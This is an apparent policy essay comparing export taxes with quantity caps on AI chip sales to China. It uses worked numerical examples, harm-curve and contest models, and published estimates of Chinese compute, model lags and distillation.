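Hill's tax goes wrong because officials misjudge demand. Kang studies a regulator who knows the demand and the average harm per unit, but not which buyers cause the harm. This regulator also uses a worst-case rule, but can choose any schedule of charges, including one that rises with the amount bought. The best policy is a ceiling on each buyer's purchases, with no charge below it.

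Suppose four Chinese companies would buy 50,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 300,000 chips under a tax, and the harm per chip, averaged across the companies, is $10,000. If all four are equally dangerous, the total harm is $5 billion. If the largest buyer does all the harm, each of its chips must do $40,000 of harm to give the same average, and the total is $12 billion. A cap of 125,000 chips per company would limit the total to $5 billion, whichever company was dangerous.

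More elaborate charges don't solve this problem. Under any price schedule that lets companies choose how many chips to buy, those that value chips more will buy at least as many as those that value them less. In the worst case, the harm is concentrated among the companies that value chips most, so the total harm depends only on the largest purchase. Charging the smaller buyers would discourage useful sales without reducing this worst-case harm.

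Kang finds that a ceiling is also best if the regulator knows that keener buyers do more harm, but that a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best if it knows they do less. A government that can't tell which is true should therefore set a ceiling.

Kang applies the same reasoning to an entire industry whose costs and benefits may be correlated in an unknown way, and finds that a fixed total limit is best. In this version, each unit does the same damage however many there are, and under Weitzman's assumptions a tax would then work perfectly. The limit is better here only because the worst-case rule allows for a strong enough link between demand and harm.

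The American limit on H200 chips per Chinese buyer resembles Kang's ceiling, although it came with a revenue charge that Kang's policy would leave out. A ceiling on each company works only if companies can't pass chips or computing time to one another. Kang's regulator knows the average harm per chip, but the American government doesn't, so Kang's result is better evidence about how to limit individual buyers than about how many chips to allow in total.

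### When the seller thinks the danger is small

Sellers and governments may also disagree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its AI system will do. The developer can release the system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how dangerous the system is, and the developer can then expand the release or withdraw the system.

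One corrective tax would charge the developer afterwards for the harm that occurred. This works if the developer and the government have the same beliefs about the harm, but an optimistic developer expects a smaller bill and releases too much. In the flat-harm chip example, a seller that expected half as much harm as the government expected would export 900,000 chips under such a charge instead of 500,000. The charge works even less well if the law limits what a company can be made to pay. The damage from a war, for example, could far exceed a chip company's revenue.

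The government could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can work if the government knows the developer's beliefs and adjusts the tax to them. But those beliefs are private, and a developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate set for the average developer leads some to test on too many people and others on too few.

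In one model, a two-stage quantity rule produces the best outcome without requiring the government to know what the developer believes. The government first caps the number of users in a test, or allows full release if the expected danger is low. After a test, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the system.

The argument applies only partly to chip exports. If Nvidia must pay a $20,000 tax on each chip at sale, its opinion of the Chinese military makes little difference to how many it sells. In the model, too, a simple tax works in the second stage, where the government can set it at zero or take all the revenue. The hard part is choosing how much to test. Under a comparable chip policy, the government would allow a small first batch, check where the chips went and how they were used, and then decide whether to allow more. But the model assumes that the government can reverse the first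 release. If it can't, the best policy in the model is to approve or forbid the release at the start.

Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a complicated enough tax could reproduce their quantity rule, for example by confiscating all revenue from a developer that departed from the best plan. They argue against simple taxes, but accept that charging for harm works well when developers know much more than the government, disagreement is limited, and the government can enforce liability.

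### Which worst cases to admit

A worst-case rule protects a government against a confident guess that turns out to be wrong, but it can also make the policy depend on a very unlikely scenario. In the chip example, no chip is expected to be worth more than $30,000. If officials include a single scenario in which even the first chip does more harm than that, Hill's rule in its strictest form sets the cap at zero. If they leave that scenario out, the cap may be 500,000. So officials still have to consider probabilities when they judge which scenarios are too unlikely to count.

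Kang's result is sensitive in the same way. In the example with four companies, the worst case was one company doing $40,000 of harm per chip and the others doing none. If officials knew that no company could do more than $20,000 per chip, at least two would have to be dangerous, and the worst harm under the tax would fall from $12 billion to $8 billion. Kang notes that a regulator with good information about the harm should use ordinary probabilities instead, and that governments should weigh the cost of gathering more information against its benefits.

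Planning for the worst case can also favour more exports. An official may fear that refusing sales will speed up China's own chip industry and leave the United States with less influence. If the official counts this among the possible outcomes, a strict cap also has a bad worst case.

Hill tested a less cautious rule that gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Quantity limits still usually did better than taxes when the worst case had enough weight. When it had less, neither was consistently better.

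Adar and Griffin thought that policy under uncertainty should maximise expected welfare, and suggested trying several probability distributions to see whether the answer changed. That seems reasonable for chips. Suppose officials in the flat-harm example can't tell whether harm per chip moves by $2,000 with demand or not at all. The tax is $200 million worse than the cap if there is a link and $200 million better if there isn't, so they should choose the cap if they think a link is more likely than not. Under a worst-case rule, they would choose the cap even if they put the chance of a link at 1 percent, at an expected cost of $196 million relative to the tax.

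## What it means for harm to rise faster than compute

In the running example, the steep harm line favours a cap and the flat one favours a tax, but both lines are invented. To draw a real one, officials would have to know how the harm from a rival's AI changes as the rival gets more compute. They could not choose between a tax and a cap knowing only that the harm would be catastrophic or would grow exponentially, which is how people who worry about it often describe it.

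### Large harm and steep harm

Harm is linear if every chip adds the same amount, so that marginal harm is flat. It is convex if each chip adds more than the one before, and saturating if each adds less. For example, an intelligence agency that already had enough compute to read everything it intercepted might gain little from more. Harm has a threshold if it stays small until the rival's compute passes some level, and then jumps.

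Harms from the same cause can grow in different ways. *Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality Associated with Ambient Air Pollution* found that the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease rises steeply at low exposures to fine particles and then flattens out, while the risk from lung cancer is close to linear. Chips could likewise do one kind of damage that levels off as compute grows and another that keeps rising, and the harm line has to add the two together.

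Harm can also be very large without being steep. Suppose every chip exported to China does $25,000 of harm, however many the country already has. The first 500,000 chips then do $12.5 billion of harm, compared with $5 billion under the steep line. But because the harm line is flat, a tax of $25,000 beats the best cap by $400 million. Exports average 250,000 under this tax, half as many as in the steep case.

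### Exponential in capability, but not in compute

Chips do harm by making AI more capable, and capability tends to grow much more slowly than compute. Let C be the rival's compute and K the capability of its AI, and suppose that K = k ln C. Each doubling of compute then adds the same amount to capability. Suppose also that harm grows exponentially with capability, as e^(gK). Combining the two gives

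**Harm = e^(gk ln C) = C^(gk)**

The logarithm undoes the exponential, so harm is a power of compute, C^(gk). The exponent gk is roughly the percentage by which harm rises when compute rises by 1 percent. Marginal harm is gk × C^(gk − 1), which increases with compute only if gk is greater than 1.

| gk | Total harm if compute quadruples | Harm from the next chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | Halves |
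| 1 | Quadruples | Stays the same |
| 2 | Rises sixteenfold | Quadruples |

Two officials could therefore agree that harm grows exponentially with capability but disagree about whether each additional chip adds more harm than the one before.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If harm grew in the same way, gk would rise with compute and could eventually pass 1. If harm grew only with the square or cube of capability, marginal harm would eventually fall. Altman was writing about benefits and gave no figures for how fast they would grow.

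*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a logarithmic curve of this kind to AI test results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete grows slightly more slowly than the square root of training compute. Neither paper measures harm, so g remains unknown.

The exponent also determines whether uncertainty about a rival's compute raises or lowers expected harm. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) showed for climate change that when damage is convex, greater uncertainty about warming always raises expected damage. If harm is the square of compute, a rival equally likely to have one or three units of compute does an expected 5 units of harm, while a rival certain to have two does 4. If harm is the square root of compute, the uncertain rival does slightly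 less expected harm than the certain one. So when harm grows more slowly than compute, the swings in exports under a tax reduce expected harm.

A cap is better only if harm rises faster than value falls, which an exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee. It also depends on how much compute the rival already has. Both harm lines in the running example are consistent with harm that grows with the square of compute. The steep line, 4q, fits a rival that starts with no chips, while the flat line, 15 + q, fits one that already has 1.5 million chips, so another 100,000 makes little proportional difference.

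More generally, if harm is proportional to total compute raised to the power p, the slope of marginal harm is (p − 1) times marginal harm divided by total compute. Suppose the value and harm lines still cross at 500,000 exports and $20,000. The cap is then better than a tax once p passes 1.5 for the rival that starts with no chips, and once p passes 3 for the rival that starts with 1.5 million.

### Pizer's simulated catastrophes

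Climate economists have argued for decades about whether harm rises steeply. Most of their studies favoured a carbon tax, on the assumption that each extra ton of carbon did about the same damage. Critics replied that a climate catastrophe would make the damage from each extra ton rise steeply, which would favour a cap. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) tested this across more than a thousand possible futures, using a modified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. The futures differed in economic growth, the cost of cutting emissions, how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and other factors.

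Pizer varied how quickly damage rose with temperature in the simulations by changing an exponent. Three degrees of warming cost about 1.3 percent of world output whatever the exponent, but six degrees cost 4.9 percent with an exponent of 2, 45 percent with an exponent of 6, and nearly all output with an exponent of 12. A high exponent therefore acts like a threshold at three degrees, with little damage below it and catastrophic damage not far above. For each exponent, Pizer looked for the best tax and the best cap with tradable permits, both fixed in advance for fifty years.

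With an exponent of 2, the best tax gained $138 billion over doing nothing, and the best cap gained only $20 billion. The tax stayed ahead until the exponent reached 6. With an exponent of 12, both gained more than $34 trillion, and the cap was ahead by more than $600 billion, only about 2 percent of the gain. The best cap did not beat the best tax by more than 10 percent at any exponent.

Pizer gave two reasons for this. First, avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy that does so gets nearly all of the available gain. The best tax, which rose from $35 a ton of carbon in 2010 to more than $500 in 2060, was high enough to prevent catastrophe even in the worst futures, though it cut emissions more than necessary in many others. Second, a cap limits emissions, while the damage depends on temperature. In the model, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could cause about 1.5 to 4.4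 degrees of warming. To be safe, the cap had to be set for the upper end of that range, so it too was stricter than necessary in most futures.

The first reason applies less well to chips. Suppose each exported chip does $10,000 of ordinary harm, and exporting more than 600,000 chips also causes a $100 billion catastrophe. The best cap is 600,000. A tax is equally safe only if it holds exports to 600,000 even when demand is strong. That requires a tax of $22,000 a chip, which reduces exports to 200,000 when demand is weak. The cap is $1.6 billion better on average, which is less than 2 percent of what either policy gains over unrestricted sales.

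But the United States is starting from tight controls, and a ban would also prevent the catastrophe. Compared with a ban, the cap yields a gain of $8.4 billion and the tax a gain of $6.8 billion. The cap's gain is almost a quarter larger than the tax's, so the choice between them matters much more than it seems from Pizer's percentages.

Pizer also warned that a tax might not rule out a catastrophe. It could in the simulations because they included only a finite number of futures. In the chip example, suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a crash programme that makes chips worth $20,000 more than expected. Exports under the $22,000 tax would then jump to 1.4 million, and this possibility adds about $1 billion to expected harm. A tax high enough to prevent the jump would stop all sales at other times, whereas a cap of 600,000 would prevent it without being changed.

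### A threshold in an unknown place

In the simulations, the threshold was three degrees and policymakers knew this. That favours the cap, because policymakers can set a limit just short of a threshold only if they know where it is. Pizer showed that uncertainty about the threshold "smears" the sharp bend in the damage curve. If the threshold could be anywhere from well below today's temperature to nine degrees above the pre-industrial level, expected damage rises smoothly, much as it does with an exponent of 2.

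Suppose a $40 billion catastrophe is equally likely to begin anywhere in the first two million chips exported. Each chip then has a one-in-two-million chance of setting it off, so its expected harm is $20,000. Marginal expected harm is constant across those chips, even though the actual harm would come as a single jump. A tax of $20,000 per chip is ideal, and it beats the best cap by $400 million.

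If officials narrowed the threshold to between 550,000 and 650,000 chips, each chip in that range would add $400,000 of expected harm and the earlier ones would add none. The line would be almost vertical, and a cap just below 550,000 would be much safer than a tax. Weitzman's suggestion that harm might jump at the point where an attacker's forces overcome a defence likewise supports a cap only if officials have a fair idea of where that point is.

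Uncertainty about where the threshold is can still justify much stricter policy. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and is equally likely to be triggered by any of the first two million chips, each chip does $50,000 of expected harm, and none is worth selling. If officials knew that the threshold was at 600,000, they could safely sell that many. Similarly, Barrett (2013) found in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that uncertainty about how bad a climate catastrophe would be didn't affect the results for treaties, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay usually made cooperation collapse.

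Pizer's second reason, that a cap controls only a cause of the harm, probably applies even more strongly to chips than to carbon. An American export cap doesn't limit the chips China makes itself or the quality of its algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. If a dangerous capability needed 600,000 chips this year, it might need 100,000 next year at the sixfold rate, or 12,000 at the fiftyfold rate. A cap set for the worst case would usually be far stricter than necessary.

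For policy purposes, doubt about algorithms is the same as doubt about the threshold, because both leave officials unsure how many chips it takes to cross it. A tax faces this doubt too, along with uncertainty about demand, so a cap still has the advantage if the harm line remains steep enough after accounting for the doubt. But anyone who favours a cap because of a threshold should be able to say roughly how many chips it would take to reach it.

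### Harm that depends on who is ahead

The thresholds so far depend on the rival's own compute, as some dangers do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, discuss terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Neither danger requires the rival to be ahead of anyone. But they also fear that one state could use AI to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that danger depends on the gap between the rivals.

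If the danger depends only on the ratio between the two sides' compute, doubling both leaves it unchanged but halves the harm from each extra chip. A tax or cap that was right at first would become too strict as compute grew on both sides.

Economists model such rivalries as contests. In one standard version, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared with an alternative, a side with resources C₁ facing a side with C₂ wins with probability

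**C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)**

where m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. If m is 1 or less, each addition to a side's resources helps it less than the one before. If m is 2, additions help more and more until that side has about 58 percent of its opponent's resources, and then less and less. As m grows, the turning point approaches equality. In the limit the larger side always wins, as in Lanchester's equations of military combat.

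Hirshleifer thought the difference between the two sides' forces was often a better guide to the outcome than their ratio, partly because a small change matters most when armies are nearly equal. For AI, the two versions can be equivalent. If capability is the logarithm of compute, a difference in capability corresponds to a ratio of compute. Applying Hirshleifer's difference formula to capability then gives the ratio formula for compute, with m equal to k times the steepness of the contest in capability.

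The table shows how many percentage points the rival's chance of winning rises when its compute grows by a tenth of the home country's compute.

| Rival's compute as a share of the home country's | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 7.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| From 50% to 60% | 4.2 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| From 90% to 100% | 2.6 | 5.2 | 24.1 |
| From 150% to 160% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

If small leads decide the outcome, as in the last column, selling chips to a rival does almost no harm of this kind when the rival is far behind, but a great deal when it is nearly equal. Equality in compute then acts as a threshold, and it is easier to locate than a threshold in capability because a government can at least estimate both sides' compute. This is probably the strongest argument for a cap based on a threshold, but it assumes that compute decides the contest. If one side has better algorithms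 or more skilled researchers, the two could be evenly matched with unequal compute.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When the states are sure what it takes to build superintelligence, sharp boundaries separate the conditions under which they race from those under which they pause. Moderate uncertainty blurs those boundaries, much as it blurs Pizer's threshold.

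Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AI as capable as the best human experts in every field could dominate the others. If they are right, the probabilities in the table should be multiplied by a smaller harm, and the harm line might be fairly shallow even in a very decisive contest.

A lead can also be valuable for the time it gives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, points out that a follower must first erase the leader's advantage, which gives the leader time to respond. Suppose the home country has four times the rival's compute and compute on both sides doubles every six months, so the rival is a year behind. Doubling the rival's compute would cut the lead to six months, and doubling it again would remove the lead. The second doubling takes twice as many chips as the first but shortens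 the lead by the same six months. If harm depends only on the time lost, each further chip does less harm than the last.

### When each further chip matters less

The usual method still works as long as marginal harm falls more slowly than value, and the tax's advantage is even larger. If marginal harm fell by $1,000 for every additional 100,000 chips in the example, the tax would beat the cap by $600 million.

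If harm falls faster than value, the point where the two lines cross can be the worst place to stop. Suppose the first chip does $36,000 of harm, and the harm per chip falls by $4,000 with each further 100,000 chips until it reaches zero at 900,000. Harm then equals value at 300,000 chips, where both are $24,000. Each chip before that point does more harm than it is worth, so stopping there leaves the exporting country $900 million worse off than a ban would. Because later chips are worth more than the harm they do, selling all 1.5 million chips that the seller wants to sell leaves the country $6.3 billion better off than a ban would.

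The best policy in such cases is either unrestricted sales or a ban, and a modest change in the estimated harm can switch it from one to the other. If the first chip did $48,000 of harm instead of $36,000, and the harm from each additional chip fell at the same rate as before, unrestricted sales would leave the country $6.3 billion worse off than a ban. Any quantity in between would also be worse than a ban. Weitzman's model excludes this situation by assuming, in effect, that marginal harm rises.

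Officials who judge licences one at a time could easily keep a ban even when removing the limit altogether would be better. If the first chip is worth $30,000 but would do $36,000 of harm, they would be right to refuse that sale on its own, and they would reach the same conclusion about each small batch. Threshold harm can lead to the same mistake, because further chips may do little extra damage once the rival has crossed the threshold.

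The best policy can also depend on how much compute the rival already has. Tahvonen and Salo (1996), in *Nonconvexities in optimal pollution accumulation*, pointed out that most models of accumulating pollution assume damage can grow without limit. When they relaxed this and another common assumption, they found pollution could have several stable levels, with cutoffs that determine which is best in the long run.

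The $48,000 example has such a cutoff. A ban is best if the rival starts with no chips. But if it already has 600,000, the next chip does only $24,000 of harm, and unrestricted sales would leave the exporting country about $15 billion better off than a ban. Someone who thinks harm saturates could therefore support a ban at first and want to lift it after enough chips had got through, while someone who thinks harm is convex would take those chips as a reason to tighten the controls.

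## Evidence on how much harm each further chip adds

An exported chip causes harm in three stages. It adds to the rival's compute, the rival uses that compute to build better models or run more copies of them, and those models do some damage. Researchers have measured the first stage fairly well and the second roughly, but they rely mostly on judgement for the third.

The choice between a tax and a cap depends on how harm changes over the range of exports a government might allow, which for Nvidia's H200 runs from zero to perhaps three million chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the real question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. It cited an estimate that China would buy more than two million within a year if nothing stopped it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered sales of three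 million in 2026, more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

### How far exports move the compute ratio

The compute ratio is one country's total AI compute divided by its rival's. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in April 2026, puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

How much harm each further chip adds depends on which chips count as China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes the compute Chinese companies get by every route, and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), out of about 20 million worldwide. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. A separate estimate, based on the compute China's models would need, was nearly the same.

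About a million of the 2.8 million were chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, the least certain part of the total. Counting the rented chips, the rest of the world had only about six times as much compute as China, compared with about ten times without them, which is close to the April estimate. Smuggling may also put the true total above the middle of ChinaTalk's range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

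The effect of exports looks much larger in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress, which counted only compute produced in 2026. It estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of that compute as China with no exports and no smuggling, but only 1.3 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales.

Part of that spread comes from how chips store numbers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can run three times as fast with four bits per number as with eight, while the H200 can't calculate in four bits. The sales would reduce the American lead from 21:1 to between 4.0:1 and 1.3:1 if developers keep to eight bits, and from 49:1 to between 6.7:1 and 2.1:1 if they move to four.

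The rest comes from assumptions about the market. Institute for Progress assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, and get 70 percent as much compute for the money. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling. It also assumed that, if supplies were tight, manufacturers might make fewer Blackwells for American customers to make H200s for China. These scenarios describe what could happen if Beijing let its companies buy freely, which it did not do for much of 2026.

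Older chips keep working, so a comparison with one year's production exaggerates the change in total compute. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so two million of them would raise China's compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 4.8 million, or by about 70 percent. American compute is also growing fast. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, the top Blackwell chip, in 2026, or roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. Two million H200s would be less than an eighth of that.

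Each H200 adds the same amount of compute, so the first step, from chips to compute, is close to linear. This assumes that an exported chip doesn't replace a Chinese one. The Institute for Progress thinks it wouldn't, because China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's, measured by compute.

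Chinese chip production could matter much more by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the gap between America's installed compute and all the compute available to Chinese firms. If China's chip industry grows slowly, the American lead in 2030 is 17 to 1 under strict controls and 5 to 1 under a more permissive policy. If the industry grows quickly, the lead is 5 to 1 under strict controls and 3 to 1 under the more permissive policy. Strict controls therefore increase the American lead much more when China can make few chips of its own.

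National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips sit in one place, which matters for the largest training runs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that one of China's biggest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much computing equipment those units could cool, and used Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips were inside.

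Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

By this measure, a small number of exported chips could make a large difference. The 100,000 H200s that American licences reportedly allowed each Chinese buyer would make a larger site than Horinger if the buyer could put them all in one building. A second 100,000 would double that site, and a third would enlarge it by only half. If the danger comes from China having one very large training site, the first chips exported may add the most harm.

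### What a tenfold gap has cost China

More compute makes models better, but each addition helps less than the last, as in the logarithmic curve described earlier. Two trends allow a rough estimate of the benefit in months of progress. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Together, these trends are equivalent to the leaders' compute growing about twelvefold a year. A developer with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the compute would then be about eleven months behind, and each doubling of its compute would recover a little over three months. If better algorithms instead cut the compute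 needed to a sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the lag would be less than nine months.

Two million H200s would bring Chinese models forward by about two and a half months, assuming the slower estimate of algorithmic progress and that Chinese developers' largest training runs grew in line with the country's total compute. Each further chip would bring the models forward by less, with the first million accounting for one and a half months and the second for just over one.

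Evaluators have found lags of about the right size. In its technical report for V4, a model released in 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek conceded that the model trailed the best ones by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Other estimates put China's lag at about seven months. The US government's evaluators estimated it at about eight, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

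The US and China look closer on test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. These figures are hard to compare with a lag in months, because scores converge when a test becomes easy for both sides, even if one side is still well ahead on harder work.

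Chinese developers have lagged American ones by less than a year despite a compute disadvantage of between six and twelve to one. This is consistent with diminishing returns from additional chips, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chips, because Chinese developers could also copy algorithms and learn from American models.

Barnett studied how much compute it takes to invent better algorithms. The study covered 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, that were used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each improvement. A team with only eight H100 chips could still have developed about half of them, as could a team limited to the total computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow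 algorithmic progress in rival states.

The study counted only published experiments, so it left out failed attempts, most later checks at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. The computation behind a typical improvement also grew about two and a half times a year, and on current trends the median improvement in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. China has far more than that, but a developer with more chips can still try more ideas at once. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, which it presumably would not have done if eight chips were enough. Extra chips probably speed up Chinese research, but Barnett's results give no reason to expect a sudden jump at any particular number of chips.

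### Distillation

Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter essay *AI* that Chinese companies stayed close to the American frontier through smuggled chips, rented chips, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Distillation weakens the link between chips and capability. A company that can learn from a rival's stronger model needs less compute to approach that model's capability, so withholding chips holds the company back less. Distillation helps much less with overtaking the rival, because there is then no stronger model to learn from. A company that relies on distillation might therefore gain little from more chips until it has nearly caught up, and much more once it tries to take the lead.

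The harm from a chip therefore depends partly on how well American companies guard their models. If these companies could stop distillation, Chinese developers would fall further behind, but each additional chip might then help them more. If a government blocked distillation, its existing tax on chips could become too low.

Events in late 2026 may provide some evidence of how much distillation mattered. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the American government and American AI companies were jointly clamping down on tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. The same month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months. If it does, the chip controls and the action against distillation will both be plausible explanations, and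 it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Running more copies

A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, so the number of copies grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. Two million H200s might advance China's best model by only a few months, but they would let China run about 70 percent more copies of whatever model it had.

The usual measure of compute, which is based on arithmetic speed, understates China's capacity to run AI models. Running a model tends to depend more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, is slow at arithmetic but has plenty of bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts roughly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running models.

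The H200 is also more competitive for this work than its age suggests. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as thirty times better at running models. Institute for Progress found that this figure compared Blackwell's best performance with the H200's worst and ignored the H200's lower price. It estimated that, for the same money, the two were nearly equal on many tasks, and Blackwell was up to five times better on the tasks that suited it most. For training, Blackwell was about 1.5 times better.

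Twice as many copies of an AI agent could search twice as many networks for weaknesses, until they ran out of useful targets. In that case, each further chip would add the same amount of harm at first and less later.

But more chips both improve the model and allow more copies of it to run, and the two effects compound. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can complete grows roughly with the square root of compute. The number of copies grows in proportion to compute. If the danger from each copy is proportional to the length of task it can complete, which is only a guess, total harm grows with compute to the power of about 1.5, and marginal harm rises gently. Doubling China's compute would then make total harm a little less than three times as large.

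### From capability to harm

Anthropic attributed one espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Anthropic's own AI agent, so they didn't need advanced chips in China. More Chinese compute would have helped them mainly by letting them run a similar model where no American company could detect them and cut off their access.

*Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that American companies can't control how a buyer uses a chip once Nvidia has sold it, and that a buyer with enough hardware and a copy of a model can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The article calls the military risk serious but doesn't try to measure it. It reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 AI models in 2024 on American hardware. This shows that they depended heavily on American chips overall, but one more chip could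 still have added little.

The Institute for Progress estimates how chip exports affect America's lead in compute. It argues that a large lead lets American companies train better models, support more AI developers and run more capable agents, but it doesn't estimate how much the country would lose, militarily or economically, if the lead shrank from 10:1 to 5:1.

In testimony to a House committee, Chan said that Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more on tests ranging from mathematics to long tasks for AI agents. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Neither statement shows how much a few months' progress at mathematics or coding would change what those agencies could do. All the measurements in this section are consistent with a harm of either $5,000 or $50,000 per chip.

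### Whether compute decides the contest

Some analysts think compute will largely settle who leads in AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that chip controls are really about advanced AI systems, which need more and more compute. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and by 2030 a leading model might take millions. Carnegie Endowment adds that a lead compounds, because more chips make for better products, which bring in more revenue to spend on research. Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome because it competes with Chinese developers, warns of an authoritarian victory "on the back of American compute". According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Chinese commentators who want their country to buy H200s similarly say that it will be at a serious disadvantage without them.

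Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and a race to artificial general intelligence mattered. But it argues that Chinese policymakers care more about other races, such as making models efficient and getting people to use them. A country without the best model could still gain a military advantage by deploying an adequate one sooner. Sastry and colleagues point out that specialised military systems may need little compute in any case. On this view, each extra chip adds little harm, and no more than the one before it.

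The first view doesn't necessarily make the harm line steep either. Suppose losing the contest would cost the United States and its allies $1 trillion, and China starts with 2.8 million H100-equivalents against 17.2 million for everyone else. In the contest formula from the previous section, m measures how decisive an advantage in compute is. If m is 2, the first exported H200 does about $18,000 of expected harm and the two-millionth about $28,000. Marginal harm rises by only about $500 per 100,000 chips, a gentler slope than even the flat-harm line in the running example. If m is 10, all two million chips together do less than $3 million of expected harm, because China is still too far behind for the extra compute to improve its chances much.

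The result would be very different if only the newest chips counted. In the Institute for Progress's most extreme scenario, China gets nearly as much 2026 compute as the United States, and in a highly decisive contest the last chips before parity are extremely dangerous. People who believe compute decides the contest should therefore say whether they mean all the chips a country has or only those it has just installed.

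Harm could also rise steeply if AI began to improve itself. Rhodium Group describes "full" recursive self-improvement as the point at which models build their successors without human help, and says this may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the first country to get there could gain a decisive lead, which would make being even a few months ahead very valuable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees self-improvement as another step in ordinary development. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum, since AI companies have used AI in their own work for years, but leaves open whether the last stage would bring a sudden change.

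The running example gives a rough idea of how steep the harm line needs to be. Suppose again that harm is proportional to China's total compute raised to a power, and that the value and harm lines cross at 500,000 exports and $20,000. The table uses ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute and the low and high ends of its range.

| China's compute before the exports, in H100-equivalents | Power above which a cap is better | What doubling China's compute would then do to total harm |
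|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 3.3 | Multiply it by 10 |
| 2.8 million | 4.3 | Multiply it by 20 |
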